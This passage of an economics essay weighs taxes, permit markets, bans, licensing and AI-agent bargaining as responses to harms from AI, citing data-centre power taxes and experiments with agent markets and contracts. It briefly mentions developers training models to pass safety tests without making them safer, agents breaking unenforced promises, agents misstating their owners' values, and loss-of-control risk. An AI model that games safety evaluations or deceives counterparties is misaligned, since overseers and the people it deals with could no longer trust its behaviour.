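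A price can still discourage such a disaster even if nobody could pay for the damage. A laboratory that must pay $100 million a year has good reason to choose a safer experiment. But the charge depends on the estimate of 1 in 100,000. If the true chance could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the right charge could be between $10 million and $10 billion. A laboratory with a rich sponsor might pay the lower figure and go ahead.

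Prohibition is the only instrument left when four conditions hold: the damage would be permanent and larger than anyone could pay for, nobody could withdraw the product after release, no contained test would reveal the danger in time, and nobody can show that the chance of disaster is low enough for the benefits to justify it. If one of these conditions is false, a regulator can usually do something less drastic, such as require a test or charge for the risk.

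Applied carelessly, this test would ban almost everything, because nobody can prove that a new product has no unknown catastrophic effect. A regulator who had demanded such proof for cattle drugs would have blocked meloxicam, which is safe for vultures, along with diclofenac. Regulators would do better to check features that can be assessed without knowing the harm, such as how long a substance lasts, whether it spreads or copies itself, and how much of the world it will reach. For example, chemists knew that CFCs were extremely stable long before anyone asked what they did to ozone.

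The same features distinguish two ways of releasing an AI model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, as OpenAI did within days with the GPT-4o update. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, other people can keep copies forever. A regulator worried about unknown harms could allow the hosted version and forbid publishing the weights until the model has a long enough record. That would also give developers a reason to make their products easier to recall.

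## Putting a price on AI development and use

Some harms from AI are already clear enough to charge for. People who live near data centres can see part of the cost in their electricity bills, and lawmakers have started to respond. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sets out options ranging from a fee on the water data centres use to a surcharge on employers who replace workers. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders wants large AI companies to hand over stock to a public fund. A rival bill from Representative Greg Casar would tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

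Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list harms that taxes on AI could address: higher power and water costs near data centres, lost jobs, pollution and electronic waste, misinformation, discrimination, loss of privacy, cyberattacks and catastrophic risk. They argue that a tax can discourage a harm, move money to the people who bear it, or pay for oversight of the industry.

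Oversight costs far less than the other aims. For fiscal 2026, Congress provided up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models. Virginia hopes to raise 60 times as much in a year from data centres alone. A fee to fund oversight could be charged on almost anything the industry does, because it would be small and wouldn't have to change anyone's behaviour.

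A tax that discourages an activity is harder to rely on for revenue. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* points out that a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. In the straight-line example from the start, a tax of $30 raises $1,500, but a tax of $80 stops production and raises nothing. The right corrective tax depends on the damage, so a government that sets the rate to meet its budget needs will usually get it wrong.

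Faivre and Cen think some harms may be unsuited to taxation. If a lender had to pay $50 each time its AI system turned down an applicant because of race, but saved $60 with each refusal, it would keep discriminating. Pricing discrimination or loss of privacy also implies that some of it is acceptable. The pensioner in the café example would have given up a quiet evening for enough money, but a loan applicant's legal right not to be discriminated against isn't for sale, so there is no tax rate to set.

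### Whether the charge follows the harm

A corrective tax works only if its base, the quantity the government taxes, rises and falls with the harm. The table shows how five possible bases respond to four events. Tokens are the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes.

| Event | Effect on harm | Electricity used | Grid capacity reserved | Computing operations | Tokens | Revenue |
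|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips need half the power per operation | Less pollution | Falls | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| A data centre switches from gas to solar power | Less pollution | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| A new data centre does half the work it planned | Others may pay for idle power lines | Lower than planned | Same | Lower than planned | Lower than planned | Lower than planned |
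| A developer stops blocking requests for help with cyberattacks | More attacks | Hardly changes | Same | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |

Electricity and grid capacity come closest to the harm, at least in some rows. Nothing in the table picks up the cyberattacks.

### Electricity and the grid

In Ohio's data-centre corridor, the utility AEP Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Faivre and Cen count such increases as an externality. Part of the increase is only a pecuniary externality, though, because when the price of power goes up, the owners of power stations gain what residents lose.

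Wasted investment is a stronger reason to act. A utility builds lines and power stations for the demand it expects. If a data centre then uses less power than expected, regulators may let the utility recover the cost from its other customers.

Ohio responded with a tariff, a set of terms for buying power. As Faivre and Cen describe it, large data centres must pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it. Suppose a data centre reserves 100 megawatts, which cost the utility $10 million a year to provide, and uses only 40. If it paid only for what it used, it would pay $4 million and other customers might have to cover the remaining $6 million. Under the tariff it pays at least $8.5 million, leaving at most $1.5 million for other customers to cover.

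Because the charge falls on the reservation, which causes the waste, a data centre has good reason not to ask for more than it needs. But power lines last for decades, and the risk returns to other customers after 12 years. A data centre that already pays for 85 megawatts also saves nothing on this charge by cutting its use from 80 megawatts to 60.

Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 until July 2028, including for power they generate themselves. The tax is easy to run because meters already record most of this electricity.

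The rate matches the damage much less closely. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) puts average American emissions at 0.81 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, which does about 7 cents of damage at the EPA's $190 a tonne, compared with a rate of 1.1 cents. A data centre with solar panels also pays the same rate as one that burns gas, and it pays no more on the hottest afternoon of the year than at midnight. Bornstein and Bedi similarly object that an earlier proposal, a tax of 5.2 cents, would unfairly penalise data centres that rely on clean energy. Faivre and Cen add that governments should avoid charging twice for pollution that a carbon tax already covers.

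The Virginia tax also gets weaker as data centres use more electricity. The state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds the rest to operators in proportion to what they paid. Revenue reaches that limit when data centres use about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If they used twice as much, refunds would cut the effective rate to 0.55 cents per kilowatt-hour, even though the strain on the grid would be greater.

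Revenue is so far well below the limit. *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million* (Kutner, 2026) reports that the first collection, which was due to cover July and August, brought in $25 million. Reaching $600 million in a year would take $100 million every two months. Officials said they were optimistic about reaching the target, and *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly* (Scott, 2026) describes the revenue as slow to arrive, so the low figure may reflect the timing of billing more than how much power data centres use.

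Virginia also kept its sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). Suppose a 100-megawatt data centre holds $3 billion of equipment and replaces it every five years. With a 5% sales tax, the exemption would save it about $30 million a year, while the electricity tax would cost it at most $9.6 million, so the state would still be subsidising it overall.

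Tax revenue from data centre electricity could also give Virginia a stake in seeing more data centres built, because it helps hold down health insurance rates for 200,000 residents (Yancey, 2026, *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*).

Local pricing matters even more for water than for electricity. A gallon taken in a dry county does far more harm than one taken where water is plentiful, but a uniform tax would charge the same for both.

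### Computing operations and an AI permit market

A tax on computing operations would cover both training a model and running it. But it gives companies no reason to buy chips that use less power, so a tax on electricity is a better way to charge for pollution.

Bornstein and Bedi propose a permit market that tries to reward efficiency directly. It would work like this:

1. The scheme covers companies that do more than a set amount of computing. It limits the power they use for inference, which means running finished models for customers. It leaves out training, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap there would damage research.
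2. A governing body sets a benchmark, B, for how much power a unit of computing should take.
3. Each company receives free allowances equal to O × B × C. O is the amount of computing it does. C is normally 1, but the governing body can raise it for a company that uses clean power, or lower it for one that burns fossil fuels or broke the rules last year.
4. Companies trade allowances or save them for later, and pay a heavy penalty if they use more power than their allowances cover.

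Suppose two companies each do 100 units of computing and the benchmark is 1 unit of power per unit of computing. Both receive 100 allowances. The efficient company needs only 80, so it sells 20 to the inefficient one, which needs 120. Bornstein and Bedi hope small, efficient companies will earn money this way. They would give out the allowances for free to prevent "AI leakage", in which companies move abroad to avoid paying.

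In their model, a company chooses how much computing, x, to use. More computing makes its product better, with diminishing returns, and each unit costs a. Without the scheme, the best choice is

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

where k describes how the benefit of extra computing tails off. Under the scheme, each unit also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold for b, so a is replaced by a + b and the company always uses less. If k is 1 and both a and b are 0.01, computing falls from 10 units to about 7.1.

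The number of free allowances affects only profit, not the answer, for the same reason that free permits needn't affect which power plants cut sulphur. In this example, a company with allowances for more than about 8.3 units ends up better off than it was without the scheme.

But the model treats a company's allowances as fixed, while the proposal ties them to how much computing the company does, perhaps averaged over two years. A company would then have a reason to use less power per unit of computing but hardly any reason to do less computing. China's carbon market has the same weakness, so neither scheme really caps the total.

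The pollution from a single use of AI is also small. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a chatbot query uses up to 0.34 watt-hours, which implies about 2.4 cents of climate damage per 1,000 queries. An AI agent that works for hours uses far more. Even so, charging the full price of carbon would probably affect where companies get their power more than how often people use AI.

### Tokens and revenue

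Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for a token tax, a percentage added to the customer's bill for using a model. The customer's country would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would receive some of the money too. Developers with little revenue would be exempt. The tax is mainly meant to replace the wage taxes governments would lose if AI took over paid work.

Developers might under-report their tokens, so the cloud company that runs the model would check them in stages:

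1. It compares the developer's reported tokens with its own records.
2. If that fails, it charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model.
3. If that fails too, the developer has to show an auditor how the model produced its output.

Irwin and colleagues say that the first two stages are unsolved research problems, partly because a model can generate reasoning that no outsider sees. This may matter less than they suggest if the tax is a percentage of the bill, because a tax office can check the bill, as it does for other sales taxes. A company running an open model on its own chips has no bill, which is a bigger gap. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to help find such companies.

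They prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing operations because models keep getting more efficient. Suppose a developer halves the computing needed to write the code for a website. The code replaces as much human work as before, but a tax on computing raises half as much. A fixed charge per token would raise the same amount, though their own percentage tax would raise less if the developer passed on the saving. A tax on computing suits pollution better, because halving the computing roughly halves the harm.

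The proposal taxes only final consumers and exempts businesses that use AI to produce something else. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend this because taxing what businesses use in production discourages investment, but their analysis sets externalities aside. The exemption makes little sense if the tax is meant to charge for lost jobs, because a firm that replaced its accountants with AI would pay nothing, while a student who asked the same model about bookkeeping would pay the tax. The automation tax in *The AI Layoff Trap* would at least fall on the firm.

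A token tax is even worse at charging for misuse. Suppose two people each buy $1 of tokens. One translates recipes, and the other looks for a flaw in a hospital's software, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $5 million of damage.

| | Translating recipes | Attacking a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens bought | $1 | $1 |
| Expected harm to others | $0 | $5,000 |
| Token tax at 10% | $0.10 | $0.10 |

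A tax of $5,000 per session would reflect the harm from an attack, but nobody would pay that much for a harmless task like translating a recipe. If one session in 100,000 is an attack, the average harm is 5 cents per session, and a tax of that size would hardly deter an attacker. The best single rate depends on how much attackers and other users each cut back when the price rises, and attackers may not cut back at all.

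The developer can tell the two customers apart better than the tax office can. Under the token tax, it would lose a sale by refusing to help the attacker and save nothing. Liability would give it a much better reason to refuse, as long as the hospital could prove where the help came from.

Taxes on revenue or profit are even less closely tied to any particular harm. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. A tax on revenue would reach them, but a company that spent a tenth of its revenue on safety would owe as much as one with the same revenue that spent nothing. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits from very large models, though they acknowledge that this doesn't price any specific harm. Such a tax makes more sense as a way to share the gains.

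### Why catastrophic risk needs permission more than a price

Faivre and Cen's list also includes the risk that people lose control of an AI system, or that someone uses one to make a biological weapon. No tax base comes close to measuring either risk.

Suppose two companies each spend $1 billion on computing to train a model. One model forecasts the weather. The other can do AI research by itself and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, so its expected harm is $10 billion. A computing tax high enough to cover that harm would charge both companies ten times what they spent on computing, which would make the weather model too expensive to train. The 1 in 10,000 is also only a guess, so the right charge is as uncertain as it was for the virus laboratory.

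A government could tax only the largest training runs, but Faivre and Cen expect companies to rearrange their work to stay below the threshold. Faivre and Cen also consider lower taxes for models that pass safety tests. That would help if the tests were good, but a developer might train its model to pass them without making the model safer.

A tax also lets training go ahead without anyone finding out whether the danger is real. Leading proposals therefore require developers to get permission first. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined legislation that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. He has also supported taxes, but for redistribution if AI displaces workers.

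A mandatory wait costs a developer money, much as a tax does. A developer that could earn an extra $1 billion a month from a faster successor would lose $2 billion to $3 billion over a wait of two to three months. But even a rich developer can't pay to skip the wait, and testers can use the time to look for problems. The government also doesn't need to put a dollar figure on a disaster.

Requiring permission depends on tests that can detect the danger, and a 90-day wait achieves little if nobody knows what to test for. Officials can also be too strict, because they are more likely to be blamed for a disaster they allowed than for a useful model they blocked. That is a good reason to require permission only for the few models that could do irreversible damage, and to use prices for ordinary harms such as pollution.

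### Objections to taxing AI

ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) rejects a tax on computing on economic grounds. Albrecht makes the objection more precise in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, which argues that companies that make and use chips learn by doing, and that others benefit from what they learn without paying for it. If that benefit is larger than the harm, the right policy is a subsidy.

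The logic is correct, and a regulator should subtract such benefits from the tax, as with the cooling effect of sulphur from ships. But because the benefit comes from the learning and not from the power station's pollution, a government can tax the pollution and subsidise the research, which is better than letting one cancel the other.

Bornstein and Bedi think limits can even encourage innovation. Their example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which found cheaper ways to train and run models when American export rules restricted its access to chips. This shows that a company can adapt to a limit, though DeepSeek might have done better with more chips. Irwin and colleagues would delay their tax until AI profits are very large. That seems reasonable for a tax meant to replace lost revenue, but pollution does the same damage whether or not the polluter makes a profit.

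A second objection is that companies will leave. The industry had long defended its tax breaks in Virginia by threatening to leave, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. By 2026 other states were considering restrictions or even moratoriums on data centres, which weakened the threat somewhat. How much relocation matters also depends on the type of harm. A data centre that leaves to avoid paying for the strain it puts on a local grid relieves that grid, but it does more harm to the climate if it moves somewhere with dirtier power.

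As a partial answer, Irwin and colleagues propose taxing customers where they live, since customers are less likely to move than computers. But the United States has threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed American digital services in a similar way. Irwin and colleagues therefore suggest that several countries act together, because a group would be harder to punish.

The third objection is that nobody can define what to tax. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* quotes a sceptic who asks, "What counts as one robot?" It is just as hard to say whether a company that adjusts somebody else's model is an AI developer, or whether a search engine's electricity counts as AI use, and companies would relabel whatever they could to avoid the tax.

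Virginia largely avoided this problem by taxing data centres regardless of what they compute. The tax therefore applies to photo storage as well as chatbots, which is appropriate if the harm is strain on the grid but not if the harm is specific to AI. Faivre and Cen also suggest relying on companies' own advertising, so that a firm that markets its product as AI pays tax as an AI firm. This would discourage firms from exaggerating their use of AI, but a company could avoid the tax by changing its advertising.

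Lobbying is the hardest objection to answer. AI companies are rich and well organised, while the people who would benefit from a tax are scattered, so Faivre and Cen expect pressure for exemptions, narrow definitions and low rates. Virginia's law includes a refund above $600 million, expires in two years and leaves an exemption for equipment in place. These terms came out of a budget compromise and, whatever the reasons for them, all favour the industry.

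Companies can lobby over the design of an AI tax, as they can with a carbon tax. They lobby over the alternatives too, but that doesn't make a badly designed tax any better. A charge per kilowatt-hour, measured at a utility's meter, leaves less to lobby over than a discount for "safe" or "beneficial" AI, because companies can bargain over how those terms are defined.

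## Letting AI agents measure and negotiate externalities

A legislature sets one tax rate for everybody, so lobbyists can press for a lower one. AI agents, programs that act for a person or firm, might instead let people agree on the price of a harm directly with whoever causes it. That would be Coasean bargaining on a scale Coase thought impossible, and a regime with it would need far fewer official prices.

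Seb Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* gives the most detailed version of the idea. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote it in a personal capacity.

### A fee that changes from street to street

In Krier's example, a family whose child has asthma has an agent that broadcasts a price for diesel trucks entering the street. A delivery truck's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of another route and picks the cheaper one. If a neighbour in labour has to reach the hospital quickly, everyone's agents drop their prices to clear the way.

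Suppose 39 households on the street would each accept 5 cents per truck and the family wants $2, so the fee is $3.95. A detour past some warehouses costs the truck $3 in time and fuel plus 20 cents in fees, so it takes the detour. On the next street, where 40 households want 5 cents each, the truck drives through and pays $2. A city-wide diesel charge would give no reason to avoid the first street but not the second. The fee also avoids a weakness of surveys, because people who name a price here expect to be paid.

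AI agents could cheaply settle disputes over harms that are now too small to be worth pursuing. In the earlier bus example, quiet was worth $1.50 more than the music, which wouldn't cover a $20 inspector but would easily cover a cent of computing. Charging the fee means assuming that residents start with the right to clean air, and Krier agrees that assigning the starting right is a collective choice that agents can't make for people.

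### Owners who hold out

When a deal needs every neighbour's consent, one of them can block it by naming an absurd price. Krier gives the example of a developer who wants nearby homeowners to accept an ugly building, and suggests that the owners pool their agents in a bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept. The software combines these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and if the developer accepts, every owner receives the same payment. Krier argues that exaggerating is then pointless, since it doesn't raise the owner's payment and may prevent the deal.

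This works for most owners but not for the one with the highest minimum. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000, and the building is worth $120,000 to the developer. The minimums add up to $90,000, so everyone could gain. But a common price would have to be $60,000 each to satisfy all three owners, and the developer would not pay the total of $180,000. If the building were worth $240,000, the third owner could enter a minimum of $80,000 and get it. Paying each owner only their own minimum would let the first deal go through, but then all three would have a reason to exaggerate their minimums.

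Krier would also tax the price an owner claims, so anyone who says a house is worth $10 million to block a development would pay tax on $10 million. Suppose an owner would really accept $50,000 and thinks the most the developer would pay is equally likely to be anything up to $100,000. Without a tax, the owner does best by claiming $75,000. A 10% tax lowers the best claim to $70,000, and only a 50% tax lowers it to the true $50,000. The owner then owes $25,000 even if nobody builds. Krier would aim the tax at people who overclaim repeatedly, which is fairer, but identifying them would require knowing their true prices.

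Finally, a group that vetoes a project would have to compensate everyone harmed by the veto, such as people looking for a flat. This would discourage frivolous vetoes, but the owners would no longer have a full right to refuse.

### Externalities as failed bargains

Goldstein's reply to the problem of listing externalities now rests partly on the hope that AI will help measure and negotiate them. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib argue that externalities are "just bargaining failures". If bargaining were easy enough, everyone who breathes the air would bargain with polluters until pollution reached the best level. They expect AI to make it easier to process information, detect fraud, monitor compliance and commit to contracts. They also expect it to help quantify harms, so that Pigouvian taxes work better where bargaining fails.

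Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coasean Singularity* that transaction costs consist largely of work that agents could do very cheaply, such as learning prices, negotiating terms and writing contracts. An agent can also hold many negotiations at once and keep them going for months, because its time costs little. Obadia (2026) set out a similar vision for a British public research funder, with agents that "cheaply mobilise, negotiate, and verify on our behalf".

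Shahidi and colleagues are more cautious than their title suggests, and treat the overall effect on welfare as an open empirical question. Goldstein and Salib are more confident. They consider whether externalities might grow with the population, and argue that harms are almost always local, like the risk of a car crash, while effects that reach everyone tend to be good, like scientific discoveries. CFCs, leaded petrol and carbon dioxide are large exceptions, and some of them are among the worst harms anyone has had to price.

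### Bargaining over effects that nobody has noticed

Easier negotiation helps only with effects that the parties know about. The asthmatic child's family can name a price for diesel fumes because doctors have linked fumes to asthma. In 1990, an agent for a fishing club near Seattle could have offered money to save the salmon, but it wouldn't have known whom to pay or what to ask for, because nobody knew that tyre dust was killing the fish. Every agent, including the truck's, would have put the cost of that dust at zero.

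Lowering the cost of measuring externalities is more promising. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) studies two players who don't initially know their own payoffs. The upstream player's choice affects the downstream player's earnings, and both learn by trying different actions over many rounds.

Suppose a factory earns $10 a day with process A and $8 with process B, while a fishery downstream earns $3 a day when the factory uses A and $9 when it uses B. Left alone, the factory learns to use A, and the two earn $13 a day together. But the fishery can see its own earnings and which process the factory uses, so it eventually learns that B is worth $6 a day more to it. It can then offer the factory slightly more than $2 a day to use B, which raises the total to $17.

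Scheid and colleagues prove that the average loss per round never disappears without such payments, but shrinks towards zero with them, as long as the upstream player also learns from experience. Nobody has to tell the downstream player that a harm exists, so this result is the best theoretical support for the idea that agents could find harms themselves.

### What an agent would need to observe

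The fishery has advantages that victims usually lack. It has only one factory to watch, it sees the factory's choice every day, and the damage shows up immediately in its own earnings.

Smaller effects also take longer to detect. Suppose the fishery's daily earnings vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of $5. To detect an effect of d dollars at two standard errors, the fishery needs about 8 × 5²/d² days with each process. The $6 effect requires 6 days of each, while a 10-cent effect requires 20,000 days of each, or about 110 years in all.

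Agents could shorten the time this takes by sharing data. If 1,000 similar fisheries pooled their records, and their catches varied independently, 40 days would be enough. Pooling would help much less if the same weather affected all their catches.

To find an undiscovered harm, agents, like human investigators, would need records from before the activity began, a less exposed group for comparison, enough time, and a second test to identify false alarms. They would also have to watch outcomes that don't affect their owners, since an agent that tracks only a family's health and spending won't notice dying fish. And they would need to know who released what, where and when, including ingredients that firms keep secret.

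Agents with access to Indian death records, vulture counts and sales of cattle drugs might have spotted the vultures' importance years earlier. They would have found the harm from leaded petrol much harder to detect, because every child was exposed to it and so they would have had no unexposed group for comparison.

Krier thinks privacy techniques could let agents combine personal data without exposing it. But a reader who commented at the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, objected that many of Krier's examples assume data sharing that doesn't happen today. A family might share its medical records in the hope of compensation, but a manufacturer that suspects its product is harmful has a strong incentive to keep its records private. The agents would therefore probably still depend on a government that could order disclosure.

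### Free-riding in large groups

Krier expects agents to solve the problem of organising victims. If a factory proposes to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could instantly form a coalition and demand a single price.

Even when agents make communication easy, residents still have a reason to let others pay. Suppose the factory already has the right to pollute and would stop for $400,000. Stopping is worth $100 to each of 10,000 residents, so each could pay $40 and come out ahead. But a resident whose agent says that clean air is worth nothing to them saves the $40 and almost certainly gets the clean air anyway. An agent that serves only that resident has a reason to say this, and a more skilful agent will say it more convincingly. If enough agents do the same, the deal collapses. A contract that binds only if all 10,000 pay would remove the temptation, but it would also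 let any one of them hold out.

The automating firms that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe have a similar problem. Bargaining between workers and their own employer doesn't cover the loss that falls on other firms, and a pact among the firms breaks down. Suppose the seven firms in the earlier example agreed to automate only 35% of tasks. If one firm left the pact, it would automate 65% and the other six would move to 40%. Averaged over all its tasks, it would gain $4.50 from its own extra automation and lose only $1.50 in sales from the other firms' extra automation, so it would leave. A pact to reduce smoke can fail in the same way. A tax avoids the problem because nobody can opt out of it.

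### Unequal agents

The best evidence on unequal agents comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a real market in which Claude models traded belongings for 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent then had $100 to spend. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals without checking with anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the goods.

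Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market as experiments. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent did, in a market where the average price was about $20. One broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku.

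The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals as equally fair. Of 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect, so a person couldn't easily make up for a weak model with better instructions. This was a friendly market among colleagues, and the gap could be larger when companies negotiate with strangers.

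In Coase's theory, a bad bargainer only gets a smaller share of the gains. But an agent can also misjudge what its owner wants. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. If an agent similarly misjudged how much a family valued clean air for a child with asthma, it could accept too little money to allow pollution, which would then continue when it should have stopped.

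Krier replies that agents will become very cheap and that governments could give poor people "agent vouchers", much as they provide public defenders. That would narrow the gap in bargaining skill, though it wouldn't help the pensioner who can afford only $60 for quiet. For choices that matter to a whole community, Krier would let each person's agent cast an equal vote instead of bidding.

Another Cosmos Institute reader worried more about enforcement, since someone with a powerful enough agent could trick the payment system. Krier's essay relies on automated escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done their part, and on courts as a last resort. Goldstein and Salib add that punishing an owner for an agent's behaviour works only if the agent shares the owner's interests. They would give legal rights and duties to AI systems that have their own goals, so that those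 systems have something to lose.

### False claims of harm

If truck fees go to residents, residents have a reason to exaggerate how much the trucks bother them. Competition limits this where trucks can choose between streets, because residents who charge too much lose the traffic and its income. Residents on the only road to a port face no such competition.

People could also invent neighbours. A hundred fake residents asking for 5 cents each would add $5 to the fee for every truck. Shahidi and colleagues expect this kind of fraud to become harder to detect as agents get better at imitating people. They discuss remedies such as iris scans that prove each account belongs to a different human. An iris scan can't show whether anyone in the house has asthma, so a doctor or an official would still have to check that claim.

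Compensation may weaken even honest victims' incentive to avoid harm. In Yandle's polluted-river example, the cheapest solution was for the person downstream to move away. If the paper mill pays that person $10,000 a year to stay, they have little reason to leave. Sending the fees to the treasury would remove this problem and most of the reward for lying, but the fee would then be an ordinary Pigouvian tax, with agents supplying some of the data.

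### People who are not yet born

Most of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide will fall on people who don't exist yet and so have no agents to negotiate for them. Goldstein and Salib hope that much longer lives will help, since someone who expects to live for thousands of years has selfish reasons to look after the distant future. They acknowledge that selfish people would still prefer investments whose benefits they can keep. But they expect some spillover, because long-lived people would gain from faster innovation and might pay for it.

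A government could appoint agents to represent future people, but it would have to decide how many people they speak for and how much they may spend. It could also have future people pay for emissions cuts by borrowing the money. Suppose it borrows $50 at 2% interest for a cut today that prevents $1,000 of damage in 50 years. People living then would inherit a debt of about $135 and avoid the $1,000 of damage. That would be a good deal for them, but it would be a government policy rather than a bargain, because they never agreed to it.

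### Harms that the agents themselves create

AI agents can also create new externalities by making it cheaper to act. Suppose an agent can write a tailored job application for 1 cent, while an employer spends $2 assessing it. Each application then imposes a cost 200 times what the applicant paid. Shahidi and colleagues cite evidence that employers are already struggling with large numbers of applications, which make it harder to find the right candidate. The researchers also expect some firms to make their prices deliberately confusing to defeat shopping agents.

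One remedy is to restore some of the cost, for instance by charging people per post on social media. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for websites, has introduced a system that lets site owners charge AI agents for crawling their pages. Shahidi and colleagues describe this as Pigouvian logic. Crawling is an easy case because site owners can count the visits and already know what causes the cost.

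More capable agents won't necessarily remove such harms. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) uses a standard traffic problem to explain why. In a version scaled to minutes, one road always takes 60 minutes, and the other takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. The second road is never slower, so every selfish agent chooses it and every trip takes 60 minutes. If half the drivers used each road, the average trip would take 45 minutes.

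Every agent is already making its best choice, so smarter agents would give the same result. The fix is a toll on the second road equal to the delay each driver adds for others. When half the drivers use that road, the trip takes 30 minutes and the toll is worth another 30 minutes. The total matches the first road's 60 minutes, so nobody has a reason to switch.

### Catastrophes that nobody can price

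Krier accepts that bargaining does little to stop someone who wants to release a deadly virus. A technology that let one person threaten civilisation would be "not an externality to be bargained over", and the state would be responsible for preventing its use. The state would also define basic rights, enforce contracts and forbid some deals outright.

This division is sensible, and it answers the criticism that Krier wants bargaining to replace government. But officials can apply it only to dangers they have recognised, and in 1950 they hadn't recognised the danger of CFCs.

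### Experiments with contracts and learned taxes

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) tests whether AI agents can keep agreements. Six language models each played a board game against a copy of itself on 80 boards. Players cross coloured squares by giving up matching chips, and on most boards at least one player needs the other's chips to reach the goal. Players could promise to use their own chips for each other's later moves, but nothing enforced these promises. On average they failed to deliver 32% of the time, ranging from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smallest Qwen model.

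In another version, the players negotiated a contract that software then enforced. Average joint scores rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 79% of the time, compared with 61% without a contract. When a judge model enforced the agreement based on the conversation, the figure fell to 46%, apparently because the players relied too heavily on incomplete agreements and stopped trading.

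On boards where only one player needed help, the enforced contract raised the weaker player's score by 68% and had no significant effect on the stronger player's. Newer models may well do better, but the game's design is a more lasting limit. It had only two players and no bystanders, so it tested promises rather than externalities.

Other studies let a learning system set the taxes. *LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses a "tax planner" that observes everything in a simulated world and learns which taxes and subsidies maximize the agents' total reward. The tax on an agent equals the amount by which its choice lowers that total. Suppose two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat, while a lone cheat earns 4 and leaves the other with nothing. Cheating on a cooperator cuts the total from 6 to 4, so the tax is 2, which leaves the cheat with 2 instead of 4. The tax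 is smaller than the harm of 3 to the other player because it subtracts the cheat's own gain of 1, but here it is enough to make cooperation the better choice.

Hua and colleagues report that the planner raised total reward well above earlier methods in two standard test games. However, it can address only harms that lower some agent's reward. If the fish in a simulated river had no effect on any agent's reward, the planner could let them all die and still achieve the highest possible total.

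*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) models a more realistic setting, in which farmers draw water from the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia, over 100 simulated years. Farmers who take more water leave less for those downstream and for the fish in the lake at the river's end. The researchers tried three language models and found that building incentives such as a Pigouvian tax into the payoffs worked better at changing the farmers' behaviour than telling the models to be altruistic. This supports using prices when agents act for people, but the researchers supplied the equations that connect irrigation to the fish.

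Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, goes further than Scheid and colleagues by letting the agent's actions change future conditions as well as current earnings. One player first learns which payments influence the other, then uses them to steer it towards the best long-run result. Helou built pollution into the accompanying simulation as a variable. *LLM Economist* (2025) also has an AI planner, which sets income taxes for simulated workers, but these taxes don't correct an externality.

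| Study | What the agents did | Where the harm came from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Traded belongings | No harm to outsiders in the design |
| Wyse and colleagues | Traded chips and made contracts | No harm to outsiders in the design |
| Scheid and colleagues | Learned to pay for a better choice | In the payoffs, but unknown to the players |
| Hua and colleagues | Set taxes for other agents | In the agents' rewards |
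| Shi and colleagues | Farmed and fished under a tax | In the researchers' equations |
| Helou | Paid another agent to change its behaviour | A pollution variable in the simulation |

In all of these studies, the designers built in every harm. Scheid and colleagues come closest to an exception, since their downstream player has to discover the harm from experience, but it can learn all it needs from its own earnings.

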